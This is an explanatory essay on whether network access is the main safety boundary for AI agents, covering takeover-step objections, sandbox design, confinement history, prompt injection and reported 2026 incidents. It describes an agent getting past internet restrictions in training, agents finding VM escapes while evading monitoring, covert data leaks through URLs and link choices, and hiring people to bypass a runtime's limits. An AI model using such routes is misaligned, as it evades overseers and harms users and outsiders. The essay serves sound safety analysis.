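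No matter how much an agent buys, it depends on people to power, cool and repair the computers it runs on. In his main Understanding AI article on the subject, Lee observed that few if any robots had the dexterity to fix overhead power lines and underground cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. An AI that attacked people would soon run out of working hardware. This is a direct objection to step 4, which requires the AI to be independent of people.

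*Contra EY* uses the pamphlet *I, Pencil* to show how far this dependence reaches. A pencil contains graphite from Sri Lanka, rubber from Indonesia and lacquer made from castor beans. The people who supply these materials need ships, railways, saws and power stations, which other people build and maintain. A server is far more complicated than a pencil, so an agent that wanted to survive would have to replace an enormous supply chain before it could do without human cooperation. Until then, it would have good reason to behave well. Some sceptics think this could give researchers years to study and correct systems more capable than themselves.

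Dependence on people deters an agent from harming them only if the agent wants to keep running and understands its own situation. An agent with no interest in its survival could do great harm while it still depended on people. *Contra EY* replies that people could already carry out most of the attacks such an agent might attempt, and that the rest would take decades to develop. But the danger of an attack grows as more parties become willing and able to attempt it. An agent's dependence on people is therefore much weaker evidence against a catastrophe than against a lasting takeover.

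According to the comment in *Contra EY*, no factory runs entirely without people, so an agent would gain less than it might seem from hijacking an automated one. Even highly automated factories make a fixed set of products and need physical changes to make anything else. They also rely on workers to bring in materials and to test or assemble the products. A 3D printer usually makes parts that somebody then has to clean up and bolt together.

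Supporters of the sufficiency argument reply that dependence on people shrinks as robots spread. In 2022, *Contra EY* pointed out that a dog-like walking robot ran for only 90 minutes on a battery. But companies have ordinary commercial reasons to improve robots, vehicles and laboratory equipment, and each improvement may remove a job in which a person could have refused to help. The dependence argument therefore applies to a particular period, and it could stop being true without any AI scheming.

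Governments might also remove the dependence deliberately. A state that feared losing an AI race could build research sites with their own power supply and protection against attack, as states did for nuclear weapons. Such sites would be close to the "AI headquarters" that Karnofsky expects AIs to seek.

Lee therefore thinks people should avoid giving AI control of weapons and important infrastructure, which he considers more useful than trying to prevent anyone from ever creating a hostile AI. One of his readers suggested banning robots with human dexterity. Another preferred a rule that a person on site must control every repair robot, with up to ten robots per operator. The first reader replied that inspectors could check for human-level dexterity more easily than for a wireless connection.

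Even now, workers can refuse to help a rogue AI only if they know they are helping one. Another reader pointed out that staff in an Amazon warehouse pick and pack whatever items the software lists. A rogue AI that controlled the software could send goods anywhere without the workers noticing, then phone people and persuade them to assemble what had arrived. Lee found the example interesting but could not see how an AI would get from traffic jams and swarms of consumer drones to taking over the world. He is probably right that the gap is large, but the example weakens the idea that human involvement is a safeguard in itself.

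### Slow institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who study the social effects of AI, make a more general argument in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They describe four stages through which AI comes to affect society: researchers develop a new capability, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits. For example, air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the consequences of failing to modernise it are enormous and increasingly obvious.

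Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that many of the limits on an AI system's power are outside the system, and should be, so that it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They do not expect progress in AI capabilities to stop, and they think neither a disappointing new model nor an impressive one should change anyone's opinion of their theory. The rapid progress of 2026 is therefore not evidence against the theory unless it also changes what AI does in the world faster than they expect.

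This argument applies most directly to step 1, since a business that can do a job may need a contract, a licence or a manager's approval before it does the job for an agent. It also applies to step 4, because power over a country's physical systems normally comes through institutions that grant it slowly.

A hostile agent could bypass much of this. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before causing harm. On deliberate misuse, they argue instead that defenders can keep up with attackers if society invests in its defences. They note that a biological attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and tacit know-how, and that governments can strengthen controls on the first two now. Slow adoption is thus a good reason to doubt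 that AI will quickly transform ordinary industries, but it offers much less protection against an agent that ignores the rules.

Critics also question the comparison with earlier technologies. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. The effects could still change suddenly later, for example once enough businesses have connected agents to their accounts and machines.

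Grace's version of the institutional argument is that a person's power depends on being able to hold property, earn a wage and get others to listen, and that people could deny these to AI systems. She expects that most AIs would not receive wages, because they do not need pay in order to work, and that the profits would go to their owners. This makes step 2, obtaining money, harder for an agent that stays within the law, and slows the gradual accumulation of wealth that could lead to step 4.

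But people who use agents want them to be able to act, and some already let them spend money within limits. An agent does not need its own money if it can direct how its user's money is spent. Grace also acknowledges that persuasive AIs might convince people to hand them power willingly. Her objection is strongest while users pay attention to what their agents do.

### Large projects attract attention

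Lee objects in most detail to step 3, the claim that nobody would recognise and stop an agent's orders. He imagines an AI that has a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers, and wants to build an army that could defeat civilisation. Almost everywhere in the developed world, it would need a permit for a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and know what the factory was for. It would have to recruit thousands of skilled workers, some of whom would realise what they were making and tell the government.

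Lee then looks for ways around this. A remote island would need a port and an airport before construction could begin, and the American government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could produce many small arms, but a global war would also require heavy weapons, which need larger sites. He admits that a superintelligent AI might think of something he cannot. Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, made a simpler version of the argument in reply to Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Scientific American quotes him asking whether humans wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off.

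Karnofsky's human allies would solve some of these problems, because one of them could be the chief executive who meets the officials. The larger difficulty for Lee is that he chose a project, an army built from nothing, that is both enormous and obviously threatening. Visibility is a strong objection to that project but a weak one to the alternatives. Companies openly build huge data centres and robot factories, and nobody stops them on the grounds that an AI might one day misuse them. If AI systems came to run such places with their owners' approval, everyone could see the construction and nobody would be alarmed. Yudkowsky's scenario needs only a few parcels and a helper, so there would be little to notice.

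Working faster makes secrecy harder, because an agent that hires more people to save time gives more people the chance to ask what the work is for. In the invented 40-step project, an agent that makes one version at a time needs about 80 attempts on average, while one that makes five versions at once finishes in about half the time but needs about 206. If each attempt has a 1% chance of alarming somebody who then stops the project, the slower project has about a 55% chance of being stopped before it finishes, and the faster one about 87%. These figures depend on the 1%, which is also invented, and an order for ordinary goods might carry a far smaller risk.

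## The view that network access is the most important boundary

The case for treating the network as the main boundary rests on four reasons: a single permission opens every online service at once, people may be unable to undo what an agent does outside its sandbox, the connection exposes outsiders who never agreed to take part, and engineers can check that a network is closed without understanding the model inside it. This case does not depend on the sufficiency argument. An agent can leak a private file or break into a stranger's server in minutes, without a factory, so someone who doubts that an online agent would ever build an army can still want to keep an untested agent off the internet.

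### One permission opens every service

Developers often give an agent tools one at a time. If the tools can only read a calendar and draft letters, a developer can list nearly everything the agent might do and decide whether to accept it. A web browser with an open connection is a single tool that can reach millions of services, none of which the developer chose. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting that gives Codex, the company's coding agent, access to every site on the internet.

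The range of services an agent can reach also grows without any decision by its developer. When RentAHuman opened, every agent that had an open internet connection and could pay gained a new way to hire people. A developer who had reviewed such an agent's abilities a month earlier would have missed it.

However, an agent that can reach a service may not be able to use it. Without an account, money or verified identity, an agent can read a shop's pages but will usually fail to order anything. Codex users can also restrict the agent to requests that fetch pages and block those that submit data. The claim that one permission opens everything is accurate for an agent with an open connection and its user's logins and bank card. It is less accurate for an agent with only the connection, although that agent could still use sites that ask for no identification or exploit security flaws in sites that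 do.

### Effects that nobody can undo

If an agent causes damage in a sandbox, its operator can delete the environment and start again from a saved copy. This matters because agents take many actions. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake on each action has about a 63% chance of making at least one in 1,000 actions, if the mistakes are independent. Recovering from a mistake inside the sandbox takes the operator some time, but a mistake outside it may have lasting effects on someone else's computer or at their home.

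Many outside effects can be reversed, as when a shop cancels an order or a bank refunds a payment. Disclosure is the clearest permanent effect, because once a secret reaches another computer, nobody can be sure of deleting every copy. OpenAI lists leaks of code and secrets among the risks of connecting Codex to the internet. Its *Agent approvals & security* explains that in the cloud version, a setup stage can go online and use passwords to install software. The system removes the passwords before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default.

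A sandbox does not protect what is inside it. An agent with access to the only copy of a family's photographs can delete them without a network connection. The sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, therefore limits which folders commands can change as well as which sites they can reach. Anthropic has argued that restricting the network is not enough if the agent's access to files stays open.

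### People who never agreed to take part

The owner of a server that an agent breaks into, unlike the user who started the agent, has not accepted any risk or hoped for any benefit. By October 2026 OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Consent is a matter of degree, though. A shop that publishes a website invites strangers to visit it, and many shops would welcome orders from agents. A restaurant gains a customer when somebody's agent books a table, but not when an agent in training makes a practice booking. Concern for outsiders is therefore a much stronger reason to disconnect agents during training and testing than during ordinary use.

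### A boundary that engineers can check

Researchers cannot yet reliably tell what a large language model will do by examining its internal workings, so safeguards that depend on the model behaving well are hard to verify. A network boundary depends on the computers around the model, so an engineer can test it by trying to connect to the internet from inside the sandbox with no AI running.

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* distinguishes Claude Code's permission system from its sandbox. The permission system evaluates a command before it runs, based on the command's text and, in one mode, a separate classifier's assessment of its safety. The sandbox restricts the command while it is running. The operating system enforces these limits, so they hold "regardless of what the model chose to run", even if a harmless-looking command does more than its name suggests.

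An engineer has to check what a setting actually blocks, not only its name. By default, if Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, the program shows a warning and runs commands without it. The sandbox also covers only shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and the programs they launch, so other tools need their own rules. In the cloud version, users can set network access to "None", but Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* notes that some traffic to Anthropic and to the code-hosting site GitHub continues by separate routes. Anthropic documents these exceptions, but a manager who saw only the word "None" would not know about them.

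OpenAI made a more serious mistake of this kind in September 2026. Its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to run, assumed that a model in training could not reach the live internet, but a configuration error made that false. Still, OpenAI could identify exactly which assumption had failed, repair it and test it again. A safety case based on a mistaken belief about the model's motives would have been much harder to correct.

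OpenAI then had teams of its own agents look for ways out of its research environments. According to a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while evading the monitoring systems, but they did find previously unknown software flaws and ways to escape from virtual machines. This is good evidence about what agents of that ability can do, but weaker evidence about a more capable successor. Engineers can therefore check a network boundary without knowing a model's goals, but they need to know how good the model is at breaking into computers to judge whether the boundary is strong enough.

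### Confinement before there were agents

The idea of confining an advanced AI is much older than coding agents, and most of its best-known early discussions were pessimistic. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge describes a proposal by Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology. Drexler suggested that people could surround superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers, then examine and use their results safely.

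Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their house, with only a limited data connection to masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He argued that over several years of their own time, the prisoners could surely devise some "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. Even perfect locks would not prevent this, because the prisoners would escape through the advice, which is the masters' reason for keeping them.

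Vinge also considered building rules into the machine's mind. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous kind. This objection applies to any restriction that makes a product worse, even if the product is not superintelligent.

In a 2009 talk, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed running simulated evolution, which he expected to be the most promising route to superhuman AI, inside virtual worlds that people create and monitor. He called this a "leakproof singularity", where "singularity" means a rapid series of AI systems, each designing a more intelligent successor. One of his rules, according to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog account of the talk, was "no red pills". The phrase comes from the film *The Matrix*, in which a red pill reveals to the hero that his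 world is a simulation.

Chalmers's version restricts the information that enters the system as well as what leaves it. An AI with no information about human beings would have difficulty planning how to manipulate them. Language models have never had this protection, because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing. A sandbox may prevent a modern model from sending an email, but it doesn't remove what the model learned about people in training.

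In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers was less hopeful about the scheme. He argued that a perfectly leakproof system would be impossible or at least pointless, since an AI has to affect people to be useful or interesting to them, and even observing it lets information out.

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analyses ways of controlling an "Oracle AI", a system that does not act in the world except by answering questions. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Even without network access, an oracle can affect the physical world through people who follow its answers.

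All these writers were considering machines far more intelligent than people, so their warnings about escape through conversation apply less directly to an agent that repairs websites. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom support the claim that cutting off an AI's means of acting probably reduces the danger without removing it, but none of the writers discussed here argued that the network was the most important boundary.

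### How coding agents treat the network

Coding agents need to run programs to be useful, which makes the question of their network access urgent. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made restricted access a normal way to use their products, but their defaults differ. The table lists the settings in their mid-2026 documentation.

| Product | Default network access | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
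| Codex on the user's computer | None for commands; web searches use a stored index | Approve single commands, or turn access on |
| Codex in the cloud | Online during setup, offline while the agent works | Allow chosen sites, or all sites |
| Claude Code's sandbox on the user's computer | The user must switch the sandbox on; each new site then needs approval | Approve sites in advance |
| Claude Code in the cloud | A list of approved sites, mainly for obtaining software | Choose no access, full access or a personal list |

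Limiting network access restricts who can influence an agent as well as whom the agent can affect. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document in the hope that an agent will follow them. OpenAI says that searching stored copies of pages reduces Codex's exposure to such attacks, although users should still treat the results as untrusted.

Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, called Codex's default of no internet access sensible. OpenAI justifies the default by citing "elevated security and safety risks", listing stolen data, malicious software and code with licence restrictions. These are mostly dangers to the user and their project, not routes to physical power. The defaults show that developers regard network access as risky, but for more ordinary reasons than Yudkowsky's. Neither company's documentation ranks the network above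 other controls, and both combine network restrictions with limits on files and requests for approval.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the company's internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and inference (running an existing model) with tool use for its most capable models, Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) reported. The pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had tested the system further by attacking it.

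OpenAI also decided not to resume training that model, even though the training process had already correctly penalised the behaviour. It acted as though a training penalty could not replace a working boundary, whereas a company that relied mainly on training for safety might have repaired the network and continued.

The pause covered tool use in a broad sense, not just internet access. This makes sense when the network controls are in doubt, because an agent might find another gap through any tool that runs code. A model without tools can only return text, so OpenAI temporarily reduced its most capable models to something close to an Oracle AI.

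In August, after an earlier security incident, OpenAI had paused only the work in its research clusters that could run code or use internet-capable tools. It then assessed each workload before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that tightening its research environments had brought great cost and delays, so it already knew that September's less selective pause would be expensive.

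OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without live internet access. The models now practise in what it calls an "offline world", a large stored copy of web content in which they can search, browse and use applications. In October the company described this as "the responsible approach" (Campbell 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). It also said that it "must always be able to prevent" one of its most advanced ("frontier") models from gaining unauthorised and arbitrary access to the live internet (*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*).

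That is the closest any major developer has come to stating the view outright, though it is narrower than a claim that the network matters most. OpenAI intends the training rule to last until better safeguards justify broader access, and in August it had described monitoring, alignment (training models to behave as intended) and security as three safeguards that support one another. Anthropic has expressed the view mostly through its actions. It began limiting its newest models' access to the open internet about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

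The simplest version, that companies should unplug their models, comes largely from the public. InfoCom reports that an anonymous OpenAI security engineer received five to ten comments saying this under almost every post on X. The engineer replied that training draws on many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments. Each change could accidentally open a gap, so staff have to keep restoring the models' isolation.

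### What the boundary costs

An agent without a network connection can write a program, check a contract or summarise a report that somebody has given it, but it cannot buy a book, reserve a table, reorder stock or write to a client. A developer therefore cannot completely block the dangerous uses of a connection without also blocking the ones customers pay for.

Isolation hampers even coding, which seems suited to it, because modern programs depend on packages, pieces of ready-made software that programmers download from online libraries. *Trusted Network Mode*, from the makers of Moltis, software for running AI agents, calls full isolation the safest option but says that it breaks any task that must install packages, fetch data or use an API. It adds that opening the network entirely defeats much of the sandbox's purpose. Codex's online setup stage and Claude Code's list of approved sites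 are attempts to allow useful downloads without unrestricted network access.

Training is easier to isolate. OpenAI says that the internet is not needed for training or for most testing, and an agent can learn to search and fill in forms using stored pages. But a shop on a stored page cannot run out of stock unexpectedly, and no real person answers an email sent in a simulation. An agent that has only worked offline will first encounter these situations when it works for a customer. Complete isolation therefore protects outsiders during testing but leaves developers knowing less about how the agent will treat them once it is in use.

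Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, has questioned a stricter policy of physically separating AI data centres from the internet. He said this would essentially mean moving research teams into the data centres, in Iowa or elsewhere, and he doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. His objection applies Vinge's point about competition to companies. OpenAI's October policy takes the smaller step of isolating its training environments, and Anthropic has made a similar move, so OpenAI is not bearing the burden entirely alone.

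The policy also applies only to training. OpenAI sells agents that browse the live web and use applications for their users, and those products would be nearly useless offline. The company therefore has to give a model internet access for most of the work it was built to do.

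## The view that network access is too crude a boundary

Critics of the network boundary say that it offers little help once an agent has to be online to do its job. In their view, connected agents have very different powers, a disconnected program can still affect the world through the people who read its output, and an agent's money and log-ins often matter more than its connection. Defenders can answer each objection, though their answers work better for some agents than for others.

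### Access comes in degrees

Coding agents show that real products don't divide neatly into sandboxed and networked ones. By default, GitHub limits its Copilot agent's internet access to a recommended list of sites, because a misled agent might leak code. Cursor's competing agent is both sandboxed and networked. It runs each job in an isolated virtual machine, but it has internet access by default and can run every command without asking.

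A five-level scale describes the differences better. The last column covers the four routes that run through people and businesses: ordering goods, contracting services, hiring workers and messaging people.

| Level of access | What the agent can do | Routes that open |
|---|---|---|
| None | Exchange no data with outside computers | None |
| Approved sites only | Use the sites on a list | Whatever the listed sites offer |
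| Reading anything | Fetch any page but submit nothing | None by design |
| Sending anything | Also fill in forms and post text, without money or a principal's accounts | Messaging, and bookings that need no payment |
| Sending with accounts and money | Also sign in, pay and accept terms for a principal | All four |

Access to a list of approved sites can let an agent do more or less than permission to read any site, depending on the list. OpenAI's ready-made list for Codex contains 71 sites, mostly sources of software. It includes GitHub, where programmers read and answer each other's messages, so an agent that could post there could communicate with people.

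A list of approved sites may not show everything an agent can use, either. Users of Claude Code in the cloud can add connectors, which link the agent to outside services. Anthropic routes connector traffic through its own servers, so a connector works even if its service is not on the list. An agent restricted to software libraries could still send an email if its user had connected a mail account that allows sending.

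Reading is the hardest level to define, because a request to read a page also sends data. The browser sends the page's address, which can contain extra text, such as the words someone typed into a search engine. An agent could put a customer's phone number in the address, and whoever runs the site would find it in their records. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that loading an image or giving the user a link to click can also send data out. Blocking forms does not prevent any of this. Some websites also confirm an email address or cancel a subscription when a visitor opens a link, so reading can complete a transaction.

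Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guide to designing secure agents, suggests letting a travel assistant open web addresses that a trusted source returned, but not ones it has written itself. This removes most of the room for a hidden message, but an agent that chooses one link from 1,024 still conveys ten bits of information to anyone who can see the choice. Four such choices would be enough to convey a ten-digit phone number, which needs about 33 bits.

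Such leaks matter more for secrets than for physical effects. A shop will not fulfil an order hidden in the address of a gardening page, so someone would have to be watching for the message and ready to act on it. Read-only access therefore blocks the four routes fairly well when the agent must rely on strangers, but not when it has an accomplice.

Defenders of the network boundary can accept that access comes in degrees, since approved lists and read-only settings are themselves network controls. They can also argue that developers can avoid having to know what other people's websites do only by giving an agent no access at all. At every higher level, safety depends on judgements about sites that may add a contact form or a marketplace next month. These degrees make "sandboxed" and "networked" too simple as descriptions of agents, but they are a weak reason to stop controlling agents' connections.

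### Programs that reach the world through readers

A program without an internet connection can write a shopping list, and if its user buys everything on it, the same parcels arrive as if the program had ordered them. People have already acted on a chatbot's output without any agent placing an order, as when a crowd gathered for a Halloween parade that did not exist.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place this kind of influence in their "mediated" category, between simulated environments, which operators can often reset, and physical ones, where a system moves objects itself. An internet connection does not determine the category. Using their scale from 0 to 5, they score four systems:

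| System | Efficacy score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 1 | It affects only the game |
| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | 2 | It influences people but cannot act online |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | It works mainly through people but can also operate software |
| A Waymo self-driving car | 4 | It acts directly on the road |

Someone relying on these scores would expect an offline chatbot to cause harms that a Go program cannot, and a disconnected agent to be less dangerous than a connected one but still more dangerous than a simulation.

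Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also note that a model's efficacy can rise sharply when a company builds it into a service with hundreds of millions of users. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in a million acts on a harmful answer. On a service with 300 million users, 300 people would do so, while among ten testers in a laboratory, probably nobody would. The model needs no network connection of its own in either setting, so a boundary based on network access would treat the two alike.

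An offline coding agent can also write a program that a company later runs with full access to its customers, suppliers and payment systems. A programmer usually approves the change first, but Zhu and Cai point out that tests cover only part of what a program should do, and that tests written by the agent may repeat its mistakes. If the programmer relies on those tests, the agent's errors can end up in a program that has network access.

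Defenders can reply that the people who read an offline program's output can also stop it from having effects, because they may ask questions, notice something odd or lose interest. An offline program also cannot choose its readers, whereas a connected agent can write to strangers until one agrees to help. This makes a large difference in the most alarming case, where an agent acts unasked and does serious harm.

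The value of the check depends on how closely people read. Zhu and Cai warn that requests for approval can be too frequent or too technical, and can arrive after the important decision. People cannot catch errors in the details if they approve only a general plan, and they may miss the one action that matters if they have to review hundreds. The reply is strong when attentive people review a model of ordinary ability, but much weaker for Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner.

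### Log-ins, signatures and money

An agent's network access can be a poor measure of what it can do. For example, one hypothetical agent can use any website but has no money and no access to its principal's accounts, while another can reach only one office-supplies shop but can spend up to $5,000 a month there on a company card.

| Route | Browsing agent | Shop agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering goods | Almost nothing, since most shops require payment | Anything in the catalogue, within the card limit |
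| Contracting services | Bookings that need no payment | Services the shop sells, such as furniture assembly |
| Hiring workers | Only people willing to work unpaid | None |
| Messaging people | Anyone with a public contact form | The shop's staff, and anyone who receives a parcel with a gift note |

In everyday use, the shop agent can do more physical damage than the browsing agent. If it orders 400 folding chairs at $12 each instead of 40, it spends $4,800 and someone receives 360 chairs too many. If the browsing agent made the same mistake, it could not complete the order without a card number.

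In the worst case, however, the browsing agent is more dangerous. The shop agent can spend at most $60,000 in a year, and the catalogue shows what it might buy. Nobody can calculate a similar limit for the browsing agent, which might find a leaked password, persuade someone to pay on its behalf or break into a server. A much more capable model would make the browsing agent far more dangerous, but would add little to the shop agent's reach unless it could also break into the shop's systems.

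Authority to sign can matter more than either, because a single signed lease may commit the principal to years of payments that no card limit controls. Zhu and Cai therefore argue that developers should not rely on an instruction such as "Handle my travel" to define an agent's authority, because it does not establish a spending limit, whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket or who may see the traveller's identity documents. They recommend limits that software can enforce on particular services, actions, amounts and periods. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it may do there.

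Some developers already restrict log-ins separately from the connection. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the cloud version of Claude Code never receives the user's sensitive credentials. The agent uses a limited credential, which a service outside the sandbox checks and exchanges for the real one. That service lets the agent upload changes only to the version of the project it is working on. The agent can therefore work on GitHub without holding a credential that would give it wider access.

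The best reply to this argument is that an agent needs a network connection to spend money, and may be able to use that connection to obtain money it was not given. The same is true of log-ins. InfoQ (2025) reports Anthropic's warning that, without network restrictions, a compromised agent could send out SSH keys, which are files that give access to other computers.

This asymmetry is a sound reason to cut off a new model from the internet when nobody yet understands its abilities. It gives less guidance about an ordinary shopping agent, which has to be online to work. The limit on that agent's payment card and the accounts it can log in to are probably better guides to the damage it is likely to do.

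### The network as one condition among several

Security specialists often treat outside communication as one of several conditions for an attack. In Willison's "lethal trifecta", an agent becomes vulnerable to data theft when it has access to private data, reads material that an attacker could have written, and can communicate externally. When all three hold, a prompt injection can make the agent send the private data out through any channel it has.

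If this classification is right, thefts should occur where all three conditions hold, and removing any one of them should stop the attack. There is some evidence for both. Willison lists 17 products in which researchers had found such a weakness, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to several coding and office assistants in mid-2025. The companies fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data could leave. This supports using network access as a boundary, because companies usually found the network exit the easiest condition to remove.

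However, the trifecta covers only data theft. The browsing agent has nothing worth stealing, so it passes the test even if it fills strangers' contact forms with nonsense. The trifecta does not cover the shop agent's 400 chairs either.

Meta's Rule of Two widens the third condition to cover any agent that can "change state or communicate externally", which includes placing an order. The other two conditions are processing untrustworthy material and having access to sensitive systems or private data. An agent may meet no more than two of the three in one session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it.

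Under Meta's rule, an assistant with less network access can need closer supervision than one with more. In Meta's examples, a research assistant may send requests and fill in forms across the web unsupervised, provided that it runs in a sandbox with little private information and no saved log-ins. A travel assistant that knows its user's private details must ask before it makes a reservation or pays a deposit, even though its browsing is much more restricted.

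In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the wider condition but objected to a diagram that labelled every pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads untrustworthy material and can change things may do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the rule covers any sensitive system, not only private ones, and that such an agent should be unable to affect systems that matter to its user's security. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

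The reply leaves outsiders unprotected. Harm to a stranger's server, or a false message sent to a stranger, may not affect the user's security. The Rule of Two works well for judging whether an attacker could turn an agent against its own user, but it is a poor guide to harm the agent does to other people, which is one of the main reasons for restricting network access. Meta also says the rule does not address an agent's own mistakes, so a shop agent could follow it fully and still order too many chairs.

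Both approaches remove a condition because filters that look for malicious instructions have performed badly. Willison describes *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Attackers who could adapt to each defence beat most of them more than 90% of the time. The 500 human entrants in a competition beat all 12.

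OpenAI's web browser, ChatGPT Atlas, shows how a company can reduce the risk from an agent without restricting its internet access. In the browser's "logged out mode", the agent can browse and act but cannot use the user's credentials. In October 2025, OpenAI recommended this mode for tasks that do not require the user's accounts, and advised people to use the logged-in mode for narrow tasks on sites they trust. Willison approved of the logged-out mode and called the logged-in mode "scary". The agent can reach the same internet in both modes, so the difference in risk comes entirely from the log-ins.

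Zhu and Cai's classification covers robots and simulated worlds as well as online agents. It sorts systems by how much authority someone has delegated to them, how long their goals and permissions last, and how directly their actions affect their surroundings. It implies that harm becomes more likely as permissions grow or outlast the task. On this view, the shop agent would pose more risk if its card still worked a year after the office was furnished. Zhu and Cai recommend spending limits and permissions that expire and can be revoked.

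They also describe a weakness that no sandbox setting can fix. An agent that pays a person can buy physical presence, access that depends on someone's identity, or social influence, in a way that "bypasses the technical boundary of its own runtime", the environment in which the agent runs. If a developer approves a single hiring site and blocks everything else, the agent can still pay a worker to open a blocked site on their own phone, sign in with their own account and report what they find. The worker could also post a letter or knock on a door. The agent's network records would show only visits to the approved site.

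## Bots that bought physical goods before language models

A program needs very little intelligence to have goods delivered if a person has already provided the money, an account and an address. Programs ordered goods online years before anyone connected a language model to a web browser, and at least two chose their purchases at random. Others followed fixed rules and could buy a thousand concert tickets in a minute.

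### A program with a gift card

In 2012 the programmer Darius Kazemi built a program that bought him things from Amazon. *Amazon Random Shopper* reproduces a post in which he explained that he enjoyed ordering something, forgetting about it and receiving it much later, "like a gift you bought yourself". He first planned to have the program buy things he'd probably like, but that seemed too boring, so he made it choose at random.

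The program took a random word from Wordnik, an online dictionary, searched for it among Amazon's books, films and music, and picked one of the results, according to VentureBeat. Kazemi had limited it to media so that he wouldn't end up with spare parts. It then filled in the delivery and payment details and placed the order. According to the gadget magazine Stuff, after each purchase it calculated how much of its monthly $50 remained and either bought something else or stopped. Its first delivery was a book by Noam Chomsky and a CD of Hungarian music, according to Truthdig's *Random Acts of Shopping*.

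Amazon handled these orders like any others. The program did much of what an agent does when it buys a book for its user, but it could not tell a good purchase from a bad one. Kazemi gave it a separate Amazon account and paid with gift cards, so it could waste at most $50 a month. This was an early version of the spending limits that Zhu and Cai now recommend for language-model agents.

### The Random Darknet Shopper

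Two years later, the artists Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo, who work together as !Mediengruppe Bitnik, had a similar program shop from a much riskier catalogue. Their Random Darknet Shopper had $100 in bitcoin to spend each week on Agora, a marketplace on the darknet, a part of the internet that people reach through software that hides who they are. According to Next Nature, a Dutch organisation that writes about technology, the program picked one item at random each week and had it shipped to the artists in Switzerland. They exhibited the purchases at the Kunst Halle in St. Gallen from 18 October 2014 to 11 January 2015.

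The purchases included counterfeit jeans, a carton of Moldovan cigarettes, a platinum Visa card, a scan of a Hungarian passport, a baseball cap with a hidden camera and a set of fire brigade master keys. The security company Sophos lists these and quotes the artists' interview with The Guardian. Smoljo said the program had bought twelve items and all had arrived. Weisskopf added that one seller could not deliver a handbag and had returned the bitcoins.

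Smoljo credited the markets, which had copied their ratings and feedback from Amazon and eBay. Dishonest sellers risked bad ratings from other buyers, so the program, like a careless human customer, was protected without having to judge whether a seller was honest. Delivery could still be slow, and a fake Sprite can with a secret compartment took almost a month to arrive, according to The World's *The Darknet is a space for vice* (2015).

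One week the program bought ten ecstasy pills. They arrived inside a DVD case, and the artists displayed them with everything else. On 12 January 2015, the day after the exhibition closed, the St. Gallen public prosecutor's office seized the whole work, including the program. The office said it wanted to destroy the drugs so that they could not endanger anyone. In a blog post three days later, the artists called the seizure "an unjustified intervention into freedom of art", CoinDesk reported.

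That April, the prosecutors returned everything except the pills. According to the artists' statement, quoted in *Police release MDMA-buying online art bot without charge* (Gorton, 2015), the prosecutors had tested the pills, found MDMA in them and destroyed them. They also concluded that the artists' possession of the drugs had been justified because the work had prompted a reasonable public debate, and took no further action. The artists announced that they and the Random Darknet Shopper had been "cleared of all charges".

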